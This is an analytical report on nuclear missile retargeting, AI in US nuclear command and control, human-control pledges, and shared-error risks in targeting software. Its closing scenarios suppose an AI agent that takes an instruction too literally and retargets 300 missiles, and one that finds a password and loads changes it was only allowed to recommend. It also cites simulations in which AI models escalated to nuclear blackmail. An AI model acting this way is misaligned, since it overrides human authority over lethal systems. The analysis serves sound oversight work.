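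Podvig doubts that short warning leads so directly to early launch. In 2019 he published notes on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defense official who helped oversee missile programs. According to Khromov, Soviet leaders could order retaliation only after nuclear warheads had exploded on Soviet territory. Until then they could send a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible without ordering one. Podvig infers that the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than most accounts suggest. His evidence comes mainly from one insider, and he acknowledges that Russia's present policy is unknown. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, sees no reason to think that today's nuclear strategies have dropped launch on warning.

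An opponent can also respond by building more missiles. If the state with 300 silos added another 100, the same 400 warheads would leave 80 silos standing instead of 44. Lieber and Press accept that counterforce may set off arms races. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP 2023) rejects this because Russia and China began expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernization program. However, the U.S. Navy received its first new fuzes about a decade before China began its large silo fields. That order does not prove that the fuzes caused China to build them.

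Counterforce strikes would also kill civilians. A 2001 study cited by Physics Today estimated that an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 8 to 15 million people through blast, fire and fallout. Russian leaders would be unlikely to see such a strike as limited, even if an American president called it that because it avoided cities.

### Does speed matter if planners assume the worst?

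Military planners usually judge an opponent by what it could do. A planner who cannot see the target data in 400 missiles would already assume that they are aimed at silos and would expect 44 silos to survive. Loading those targets would not change the plan. This limits the case against fast retargeting, because most of the threat to silos comes from the number of warheads, their accuracy and their fuzes.

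An attacker does not need fast retargeting to strike silos, because silos never move. Planners could load the coordinates years in advance, and even the old tape system would have been fast enough for a surprise attack.

Against mobile launchers, however, fast retargeting can add a threat that a worst-case planner would not already have expected from a slower force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that an attacker who did not know where Russia's mobile missiles were hidden could use 125 Minuteman warheads to set fire to 8,000 square miles of forest. With recent positions for the launchers, the attacker might need far fewer. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors are making such positions easier to get. Fast retargeting would let crews use each position before it went out of date. But a launcher can still move during the missile's flight, so speed adds to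 the threat only if the sensors are good enough.

Assuming the worst also need not lead a state to launch early. If Khromov was right, Soviet planners took seriously the possibility of a devastating American attack and hardened their missiles and command posts so that their leaders could wait. In the United States, the Scowcroft Commission reached a similar conclusion in 1983. Leitenberg reports that it accepted the vulnerability of American silos because other parts of the force would survive.

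The speed of retargeting probably matters most in a crisis, when leaders have to judge what an opponent intends as well as what it can do. Suppose they learn from a spy or an intercepted message that the other side has just retargeted its whole force. They may reasonably think an attack more likely, even though they have learned nothing new about its capabilities and the change could be routine. If retargeting took weeks, they would have time to ask for an explanation, but if it takes hours, or minutes with stored targets, they may have to decide what to do before an answer arrives.

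The other side could remove the threatening targets just as quickly, but it could not prove that it had, and it could restore them equally fast. Fast retargeting can therefore alarm an opponent in a crisis much more easily than reassure one.

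## Where automation enters, and which decisions stay with people

A change of target starts when an analyst finds a new target or learns that an old one has moved. Planners decide how much the target matters and which weapon should cover it, a commander approves the plan, and a crew loads the new data into the missile. Computers already do part of this work, and US officials want AI to do more. Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but most of these promises concern the decision to launch, not the choice of target.

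In a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Saltini and colleagues describe how AI could fit into these steps. They call the process adaptive targeting. Much of the command system is secret, so they inferred the function of some parts from public documents. Their description therefore mixes existing equipment with uses of AI they expect.

### From intelligence to a target list

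The process begins with a database of possible targets. Satellite images give the positions of fixed targets, such as silos and bunkers, while drones and ground sensors search for mobile ones. The system merges new reports with older records to keep the database current.

Planners then rank the targets by threat, strategic importance and current position. A new target may push others down the list, or planners may assign a target to a different weapon. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed this up by processing incoming intelligence and recommending which targets to put first, given the commander's objectives.

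As described, the software reorders the list automatically when it detects a change, such as a troop movement. A commander sees the new list on a screen, along with the data behind each ranking. The review therefore starts from the software's ranking, which limits the errors the commander can catch. Suppose planners have 1,000 possible targets and 400 missiles, each covering one target. If the software wrongly moves a target from 390th place to 410th, no missile will cover it. An officer who checks only the 400 assigned targets may find every one reasonable and still miss the error.

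Saltini and colleagues write that AI already supports this kind of targeting in Ukraine and Israel, but the strikes there are conventional. They name no US nuclear system that ranks targets with AI, and instead cite the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" as an essential function of NC3. The phrase is weak evidence of AI because since the 1970s American planners have wanted missiles that could switch targets quickly, and engineers met that demand with ordinary computers.

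### From the list to the missile

Traditional planning software works with fixed flight profiles and prepares strike options in advance. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate and compare options continually, and to adjust the supporting plans along with the targets. They also expect AI to prepare "technical firing solutions", a term they do not define. For Minuteman, the nearest equivalent is the set of target constants. A program in the launch control center already calculates these, so AI would add little. It would make a bigger difference by choosing the target used in the calculation.

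Commanders and targeting officers then review the proposed changes and can alter or reject them. Strategic Command and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, already use programs that show leaders their options and the likely consequences. Other programs track which nuclear forces are ready, without anyone having to ask each unit, and compose an authenticated launch message once a person has made the decision.

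Saltini and colleagues do not say that any of these programs changes targets. But the readiness data would be an obvious input for an automated controller, because a missile that goes out of service leaves its target uncovered.

Loading is probably the most automated step. Saltini and colleagues describe a shared computer network on American ships and submarines that receives targeting data by satellite or radio and routes it to the onboard systems that need it, so sailors do not have to transfer it by hand. Launch control centers on land work similarly, with targeting messages passing directly into the console that controls the missiles. This saves time and prevents copying errors, but it also removes a point at which a person might have noticed a mistake.

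### What officials plan and what outsiders infer

In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave Congress the command's first annual posture statement to include a section on AI in NC3. Cotton called AI "central" to modernizing the system and said it could be used to collect and process data, share information quickly with allies, and support decisions. He added that human judgment would remain the final authority in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and colleagues report that he did not propose that AI choose targets. They expect targeting to be a secondary use of AI, after warning and decision support.

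They also think it "highly likely" that the military has already begun to integrate advanced AI into NC3. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI has let cleared researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories test its reasoning models. Another is that Anthropic has worked with the government to assess what its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could do in the nuclear domain and what risks it posed. But outsiders can learn little about targeting from either project, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than run the command system, and the companies described their aims as research, nuclear security and the study of risks.

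A third example is a Navy data link that BAE Systems is developing to share reconnaissance and command information. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that BAE does not mention AI, but they expect the link's next version to include it. They base this expectation on the link's technical specifications, official statements and what they call hints in the Nuclear Posture Review.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. But he considers it all but certain that AI will enter neighboring systems, such as those that process intelligence.

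His claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes, in which Cotton told senators that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". His claim about what is in service is better supported, since neither he nor Saltini and colleagues identify an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles. The plan to use AI in American NC3 is public, but its use to choose nuclear targets is still speculation.

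### Three levels of automation

How much an automated controller matters depends on what it can do without a person. Three levels cover most of the possibilities:

1. **Software recommends a change.** People decide whether to make it, and they prepare and send the data.
2. **Software prepares and loads a change after approval.** A person approves a particular change, and the software does the rest.
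3. **Software makes a change alone.** It picks the new target and loads it, and people may find out only afterwards.

The president could keep sole authority over launches at every level.

The Minuteman system already automates much of the work in the second level, but people still choose the targets, as far as public sources show. Saltini and colleagues expect that in adaptive targeting, AI would recommend changes and prepare the technical data, and officers would approve the result.

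Approval in advance makes it hard to tell the second and third levels apart. Suppose an officer approves a table in January that names a replacement for every missile. In June a silo goes out of service, and a program looks up the replacement and loads the lost missile's target into it. The officer approved the rule, but nobody approved that change or checked whether the rule still made sense. This is best counted as software acting alone. It may be harmless when it affects one missile and follows a table that engineers have tested. The risk would be much greater if the officer had told an AI agent to keep every important target covered, because the agent could decide that this required retargeting hundreds of missiles.

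The time available for approval also matters. An officer who spent five minutes on each of 400 target changes would need more than 33 hours. Crews can load new targets into the whole Minuteman force in under ten hours, so an officer keeping pace with them would have about 90 seconds per missile. A government could appoint more reviewers, accept the delay, or let one officer approve all 400 changes as a batch. Batch approval would still count as human approval, but a single decision would then retarget the whole force.

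### The case for AI support

A president might have only a few minutes to decide after a warning of attack. Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that software that combines satellite and radar data more quickly would leave more of those minutes for thinking. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help distinguish real warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. They also think it could reroute messages while an enemy was destroying or jamming existing communication links.

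Cotton has argued that AI can process the huge volume of data from reconnaissance sensors and give commanders a single picture much faster than traditional methods can. Allies could add their own data to that picture. A target list built from it would be less likely to include a base that had closed or a launcher that had moved.

Shanahan is mainly worried about the risks, but he accepts several of these benefits: better early warning, more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces, new tools for monitoring arms control agreements, and safer and more reliable warheads. He thinks AI will be especially valuable, and pose little risk, in behind-the-scenes work such as warhead design and security.

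The argument for automating to save time is much stronger for warning than for targeting. A peacetime change to the coverage of silos and bunkers can wait a day for a second review. Speed helps mainly against mobile launchers, or when some missiles are lost and others have to take over their targets. In those cases, AI is useful to one side because it makes the other side's weapons easier to destroy. Shanahan warns that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an opponent's AI could reliably find its mobile launchers or submarines. Both sides would then have stronger reasons to strike first in a crisis, especially if the opponent had also automated its decisions or launches.

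### The warnings

Shanahan thinks automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He is more concerned about AI that affects nuclear decisions indirectly, through systems that nobody regards as nuclear. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports about a military site and enter the summary in a database. Months later, planners could assign a missile to the site because of that entry. People would have approved every step, but the planners would not have known that a model wrote the description they relied on.

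He therefore wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind a nuclear option. He calls current language models too brittle, biased and opaque for this work. Models have improved a great deal since he wrote that in September 2025, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to check.

Shanahan expects that enforcing what AI agents must not do will be far harder than directing them toward particular tasks. In targeting, an operator can easily tell an agent to keep every important target covered and not to change any missile without approval. But the ban has to hold in every situation the agent meets, including those nobody tested. He thinks agents would need both task direction and enforced prohibitions if they are ever to work safely in or near nuclear command, and he leaves open whether they should work there.

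Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure during a war could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) This dependence would weaken human approval even at the first level of automation, where software only recommends.

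Liao also acknowledged that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Most of the warnings rest on reasoning about complex systems rather than on recorded nuclear incidents. Experiments exist, but they are hard to apply to targeting. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, cites research at King's College London in which advanced AI models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. Pravda.Ru is a weak secondhand source, and the figure measures how models behave in a crisis rather than how often software that ranks or loads targets makes errors.

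Shanahan points out that the mere belief that a state is handing nuclear tasks to AI could also be destabilizing, even if the state has not deployed any. Public promises about human control are partly meant to prevent this, so it matters what they cover.

### Promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons

The best-known promise is a nonbinding agreement from November 2024 between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes the agreement slightly more broadly, as covering both the authorization and the execution of launches. Even on his reading, it does not cover changing targets in peacetime, because that involves neither authorizing nor executing a launch.

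Cotton's 2025 promises leave a similar gap. He reserved the final authority over nuclear use for human judgment, which doesn't cover targeting. He also told senators that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". That statement covers everything AI does, including targeting, but an officer who approved a rule once and let software apply it for years could claim to comply. Shanahan quotes the statement as a good example of a public commitment, but he wants leaders to go further and affirm human oversight and control in all aspects of the deployment and employment of nuclear weapons, which would clearly include retargeting a deployed missile.

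In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It named three areas of concern: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress did not mention targets, though a lawyer might argue that a missile with the wrong target is not functioning properly. The policy also does not ban a particular kind of software or set a test that software must pass.

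### Broader wording

Some promises of human control could cover a change of targets, depending on how governments interpret them. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions ...". In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the Pentagon used similar wording to promise that it would keep a human "in the loop".

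"Informing" plausibly covers the ranking of targets, since the ranking shapes the options a president sees. "Executing" could cover loading target data into the missiles, because a plan fails without the right data. Officials could argue instead that peacetime retargeting is routine upkeep, separate from any decision to use the weapons. Both readings are possible because neither promise lists the critical actions. The three governments also promised "involvement", which might mean only that a person approves a batch of changes.

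Because the 2022 paper does not mention AI, it applies equally to a fixed-rule program that changes targets from a table. A government could exempt such a program from the later promises about AI by saying that the program is not AI.

According to Shanahan, the State Department used almost the same language in the original draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

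The UN General Assembly addressed the issue in resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025. According to Pravda.Ru, the resolution calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and a prohibition on AI initiating strikes by itself. If that summary is accurate, the requirement for human control is very broad, because command systems also plan strikes and transmit target data. It would rule out software that retargets missiles on its own, and perhaps software that loads approved changes as well. However, this interpretation relies on a journalist's paraphrase, which may not reflect the resolution's exact wording.

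The resolution's practical effect is limited. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear-armed state supported this one. Those states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. Its report does not distinguish votes against the resolution from abstentions.

### The proposals of September 2026

Two scholars published more specific proposals in September 2026, which The Straits Times summarizes in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both scholars belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

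Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. She worried that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim would struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed prohibiting AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems.

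Limits on cyberattacks would cover a foreign AI system breaking into a command network and changing the target data. They would not stop a country from letting its own software retarget its missiles, and neither would Jiang's prohibition on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons.

Jiang's call for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" is more relevant. He fears that the two governments could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. One might mean that an officer approves every change of target, while the other means only that its president orders the launch. A shared definition could settle this, but only if the negotiators included targeting in it.

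Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, has questioned how useful the existing crisis line is. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she expects Beijing may need days to agree on a response. A force-wide change of targets could be complete well before then.

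The Straits Times reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. It also reported that in China, the Foreign Ministry department that handles nuclear arms control also handles AI, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it.

### The Shenzhen summit

Officials had a chance to go further in November 2026, when the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In September, the United States and China had already agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

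Before the summit, negotiators from China, Russia and the United States discussed a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear arsenals, according to *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a report by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg that draws on the South China Morning Post. They talked mainly about AI in command-and-control systems and about rules against automated decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia was the most cautious, because formal limits could restrict its freedom of action. Even if the talks had succeeded, such a rule would have applied to the use of weapons and not to their targets.

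The three leaders did not announce such a commitment. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their November 19 statement. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, human control or targeting. Russia's caution may explain the omission, but no published account confirms this. The new dialogue could still take up the subject.

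Trump and Xi also met separately. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

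These two phrases lead to different answers about targeting. Choosing a new target for a nuclear missile is plainly a military decision, so a person must be involved. But a change of target may not count as a major military action, because nothing moves and nobody fires. Bessent, who did not mention nuclear weapons, later restated the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should be *launched* without a human, which seems to leave targeting out.

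The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. He presented this as something for the two governments to work on, not a rule they had adopted. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

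The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A useful rule for targeting would likewise have to state whether a person must approve every change before it reaches a missile, and whether 400 changes made together count as one change.

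## How one error can reach many missiles

An officer who approves 400 target changes as one batch also approves any mistake that affects the whole batch. How far a mistake spreads depends largely on whether the missiles get their data separately or from one source. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that affects many units because they share data, software or equipment.

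### Separate errors and shared errors

Suppose each of 400 missiles has a 1-in-1,000 chance of holding wrong data. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 hold correct data is 0.999^400, or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance of at least one error. The chance that all 400 hold wrong data is 0.001^400, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose all 400 missiles use the same database, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. There is then a 1-in-1,000 chance that all 400 missiles are wrong, and otherwise all of them are right.

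| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| At least one missile wrong | 33% | 0.1% |
| Five or more wrong | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| All 400 wrong | Effectively zero | 0.1% |
| Average number wrong | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average error rate is the same whether the missiles share one database or each have their own, so it cannot be used to judge the risk of a force-wide error. A shared database makes it far more likely that no missile has an error, and inspectors have one database to examine instead of 400. But an undetected error in it affects every missile.

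Even if only one error in 100 came from a shared database and the other 99 were each confined to a single missile, the chance that all 400 missiles were wrong would still be about 1 in 100,000. Making each missile more reliable would not reduce that chance. Separate databases for the nine squadrons would help, but only if different people prepared them from different sources, because copies of one master disc would all contain the same mistakes.

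Shared errors also weaken the case for aiming two warheads at one silo. If both use the same wrong value for gravity, they may miss in the same direction.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and no public source gives the real one. The military may not know it precisely either. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) cites a National Research Council study that urged the Pentagon to abandon its standard method of predicting failure rates, because careful studies had found the method's predictions inaccurate.

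Shared errors can also be harder to notice. If one missile's data disagrees with the rest, a comparison will expose it, but a shared error leaves all the missiles in agreement. Someone then has to recognize that the data looks wrong. Officers did this on 3 June 1980, when a failed computer chip made a screen at Strategic Air Command show Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews were ordered to start their engines, and missile crews prepared for launch. The officers dismissed the warning because the number of missiles kept changing in a way that didn't fit an attack. A target a few kilometers from the intended one would not stand out like this.

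### What the missiles have in common

Each Minuteman squadron has its own cables, but much of the data comes from the same few suppliers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military, provides the silo positions and gravity values for the flight simulation, and the Combat Climatology Center provides the weather averages. According to the April 2026 instruction from Air Force Global Strike Command, the targeting database and the separate database of launch sites both take their silo positions from the same survey. Comparing the two databases could reveal a copying error but not a mistake in the survey.

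These inputs differ in how many missiles they can affect. An error in the recorded position of one silo spoils the aim of one missile, but an error in the model of the Earth's shape, or in the mass of a standard warhead and its casing, could shift the aim of every missile that uses that value.

Planners also change target assignments in batches. Borja describes how schedulers asked Strategic Command, typically 45 days ahead, to take missiles due for maintenance off important targets, and planners then combined the requests into a monthly targeting package for the entire ICBM fleet. Her source is a 2007 newsletter, so the practice may have changed. If it continues, planners could introduce a shared error in any of the twelve monthly packages each year, as well as in the annual database of attack options, though each package also gives them a chance to find one.

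### How the Air Force checks its targeting software

Any software that commands, controls, targets or retargets ICBMs needs nuclear certification, the formal finding that it is safe to use with nuclear weapons. The usual method is a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. An independent contractor studies the program while its developers are still writing it, and looks for any way in which it could contribute to five hazards:

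1. Someone arms, launches or releases a weapon without authority or by accident.
2. The weapon system operates too early or unsafely.
3. A weapon lands outside the specified boundary of its planned target.
4. A display shows false status information, or reveals secret information, in a way that weakens nuclear safety or security.
5. Secret codes are mishandled, wrongly verified or exposed to people with no right to them.

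Only the third hazard concerns where a warhead lands, and the standard is the *planned* target. If planners choose the wrong building and a program delivers the warhead precisely to it, the program has not caused this hazard.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because of a similar gap. The landing software registered a disturbance during the descent as contact with the ground and shut off the engines. As Borja points out, the program did what its specification required. The engineers had not communicated the conditions in which it would have to work.

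After the contractor's analysis, the Air Force Safety Center decides whether the software meets the criteria for use with nuclear weapons. The process includes a "bit-for-bit comparison". The instruction does not define this term, but it implies a check that every digit of a copy matches the approved program. From then on the software stays under two-person control, so no one may handle it alone, until the Air Force decertifies or destroys it. Missile units also compare each delivery with official registers before they load it. Air Force Global Strike Command's 2019 rules included the same five hazards and the same comparison, so these safeguards are well established.

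These safeguards are strongest against tampering and mix-ups. Two-person control makes it hard for someone to swap a disc in secret, but two honest people are as likely as one person to load an approved program with a hidden error. The checks on targeting discs at the missile bases are similarly limited. Staff compare the label with the current list and make sure their equipment can read the disc. The instruction does not require them to examine the targeting data, so the data's accuracy depends mainly on the 625th Squadron.

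That squadron uses some programs without nuclear certification and checks their output with certified ones. An uncertified program called MERGER produces the database of launch sites, and a certified one called QUICK verifies it. For the annual database of attack options, an uncertified planning program supplies the data, and a certified program both builds the database and verifies it.

This arrangement is sensible because a checker can be much simpler than the program it checks, and so easier to analyze. Suppose the producing program makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 databases and the checker catches 99 of every 100 errors. Then only 1 database in 100,000 would contain an undetected error. But this calculation is valid only if the errors the checker misses are unrelated to the errors the producer makes. If both programs rely on the same faulty survey, the checker may miss the error every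 time. MERGER and QUICK also run on the same computer system. Outsiders cannot tell how independent the checks are, because the instruction does not describe what each one examines.

Test flights provide another check, because the Air Force must use its operational software when it test-launches Minuteman missiles from California. A flight could expose a fault in a program that the whole force shares, but not a wrong target or silo position for a missile in Wyoming, because the test missile starts from a different place and flies to a test target.

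Tests on the ground can also catch faults that would otherwise spread. In 2015 the Pentagon tested new satellite terminals that carry nuclear messages and found that some emergency messages never arrived or arrived with corrupted content. A year later, terminal failures were still preventing realistic tests, according to Borja.

### When a unit loads the wrong software

The Air Force has a procedure for units that find incorrect software in a launch control center or a silo:

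1. The unit loads the correct version as soon as possible.
2. It reports the incident to Global Strike Command, which tells Strategic Command if necessary.
3. It carries out any corrections that headquarters orders.
4. It considers isolating the affected equipment until an investigation is complete. Another control center can take over an affected center's missiles. If the fault is in a silo, the unit can take that missile off alert and make sure that it cannot launch.
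5. It asks safety officials whether the incident requires a formal report.

Taking these steps for one silo has little effect on the force, since 399 missiles remain. They would be much harder to follow if every squadron had loaded the same faulty program. No unaffected control center would be available to take over, and isolating the missiles would take the whole force off alert. The instruction contains no separate procedure for that case, although a classified document might. Commanders would have to decide whether to disable the whole force or keep missiles on alert that might fly to the wrong place. In a crisis they would be under great pressure to keep them on alert.

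The procedure also starts only when somebody notices the error.

### The outage of October 2010

The best-documented case of one fault affecting many American ICBMs occurred at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, all five launch control centers of one squadron lost normal contact with its 50 missiles. Those missiles made up a ninth of the country's ICBMs at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

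The five centers share a communications line and take turns using it to ask the missiles for their status. One center "didn't wait to take its turn" before transmitting, according to an Air Force spokesman quoted in an official Pentagon news story, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Crews saw error messages and warnings that the launch sites were down.

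An Air Force analysis traced the problem to a circuit card in one center's computer. A maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier, and it had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch, according to VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on internal Air Force records. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the fault. They then put all 50 missiles under a single control center and soon reconnected the others, except one that stayed offline for study.

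Security cameras still showed that the missiles were in their silos, although inspecting all 50 sites in person took several hours. An airborne command post could have launched the missiles by radio, and the Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch them (Associated Press, 2010). Officials did not activate this backup because the country was not on high alert. The base's other two squadrons and the 300 missiles in Montana and North Dakota were unaffected.

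The outage weakened the "never" side of the system more, because the control centers on the ground could not block launch commands from the airborne system, as they normally can. Borja therefore considers the incident a loss of control as well as a loss of communication. Air Force officials insisted that there had been no danger of an unauthorized launch. Both accounts can be accurate, since other safeguards can still work when one fails.

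A squadron has five control centers, so if one stops transmitting, the others can take over its missiles. In 2010 the faulty center kept transmitting and jammed the line that the others depended on, so they could not take over. The fault did not spread to other squadrons because they had separate lines.

The Air Force had already briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron twice, on 5 June and 28 August 1998. Investigators found a loose card in the same type of computer and recommended a better way of installing the cards. The Air Force never carried out some of the recommendations, and it acknowledged in its 2010 report that doing so might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million on new software, equipment to detect a jammed line, and hardware to keep the cards in place.

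No published account suggests that the outage altered any target data. The outage is good evidence that one small part can affect 50 missiles at once. It is weaker evidence about wrong targets, because the jammed line set off warnings immediately, while a missile with the wrong target could continue to report normal status to its crew.

### Deliberate interference

An intruder would look for a database, program or line that many missiles share, rather than choose a missile at random, so calculations that assume independent errors do not apply to an attack.

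President Obama ordered a review of whether outsiders could interfere with the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, wrote that the review had found them vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack. But Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The findings are still secret, so the public can't check either account.

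Military officials have often argued that the equipment is safe because it is old and not connected to the internet. Borja disagrees, because old equipment can also have weaknesses and isolated military networks have been infected before. She acknowledges that none of the weaknesses she discusses would by itself let an attacker retarget and launch a missile, because the system has several layers of protection. She does not separately assess whether an attacker could change the targets without launching, which would be easier.

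### What certification can establish about learned software

Certifiers must establish whether the copy of a program in use is the approved one and whether the approved program behaves properly. For a fixed-rule program, a bit-for-bit comparison is enough to check the copy, and an analyst can study the program's behavior by reading its rules.

Two copies of a machine-learning program are just as easy to compare, since the program consists largely of numbers that the computer set during training. But the numbers contain no readable rules, so a perfect match proves only that the Air Force is running the program it tested, including any flaws the tests missed.

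*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to expect such habits. Learned systems can be brittle, failing when conditions depart from a narrow set of assumptions. They can also fit their training data too closely. Their users often see only the output and do not know what data produced it or whether someone has manipulated that data. Specialists at the study's workshops called for better tools to verify how these systems behave and for teams that deliberately try to make them fail. The study is based on workshops and a tabletop exercise, not on tests of nuclear targeting software.

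Testing can partly replace reading the code. If a program makes no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, the tester would need about 3 million randomly chosen cases without an error.

Testing on even 3 million cases would help only if they resembled real use, and there are no records of a nuclear war to test with. A program that reassigns targets might do well in thousands of trials in which one or two silos go out of service, then choose badly when 50 go out at once, as seemed to happen in 2010. If the whole force relied on that program, its mistake would be a common-cause failure.

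The April 2026 instruction does not mention machine learning. Its wording would require certification for a machine-learning program that retargets missiles, but perhaps not for one that only helps planners choose targets. The Air Force already allows an uncertified planning program to supply data for a force-wide database if a certified program verifies the result. An AI planning tool could supply data in the same way without a rule change.

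A fixed-rule checker could make such a tool safer by rejecting any target that is not on an approved list or that the missile cannot reach. But it could not check whether the tool had chosen the right target from the list, because no one can write that judgment down as a simple rule. If the tool assigned 400 missiles to 400 approved targets for a bad reason, every assignment could pass.

Retraining the program produces a different set of numbers, so the old certificate no longer applies, and the Air Force would have to pay for another analysis and wait for it. A program that kept learning while in service would stop matching its certified copy after the first update. The Air Force could freeze the program between certifications, but that would leave it out of date.

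Learned software carries much less risk as an extra check. It could compare a new targeting package with years of earlier ones and flag unusual changes for a person to examine, but it would be unable to alter anything. It might catch errors that the fixed rules miss, because it would look for different signs. Its mistakes would mostly waste time, as long as people did not treat the absence of a flag as proof that the data was right.

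## Changes that no person ordered

Missiles can end up with targets that nobody decided to give them even when the software and data contain no faults. This could happen in at least four ways, which these hypothetical scenarios illustrate:

1. **Authority delegated in advance.** A president signs a standing order that lets software retarget the surviving missiles if an attack destroys the main command posts. Two years later an earthquake cuts the cables to those posts, and the software retargets 200 missiles.
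2. **Approval without real scrutiny.** An officer has approved a program's proposals every night for two years and has never found a mistake. One night the officer approves 60 changes in four minutes and misses twelve that move missiles from one country's airfields to another country's silos.
3. **An instruction carried out too literally.** A commander tells an AI agent to load whatever target assignment would best protect the country's own missiles, expecting a few small adjustments. The agent aims 300 missiles at the opponent's silos, because destroying those would leave fewer weapons to fire back.
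4. **Action beyond authority.** An AI agent may recommend changes but not load them. It finds a maintenance password in an old file and loads the changes itself.

People made decisions in all four scenarios, but nobody decided to make the change that resulted. The scenarios need different remedies. Better password protection would stop the agent that exceeded its authority, but not the one that followed its instruction too literally, because that agent already had permission to load targets.

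### What Perimeter automated

Delegation has a real precedent, although it concerned launching rather than targeting. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which many Western writers call Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. As Podvig (2025) describes it in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the system would have worked roughly like this:

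1. Leaders who suspected an attack would send the preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible. It also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. The reserve post would have to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded.
3. It would also have to establish that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.
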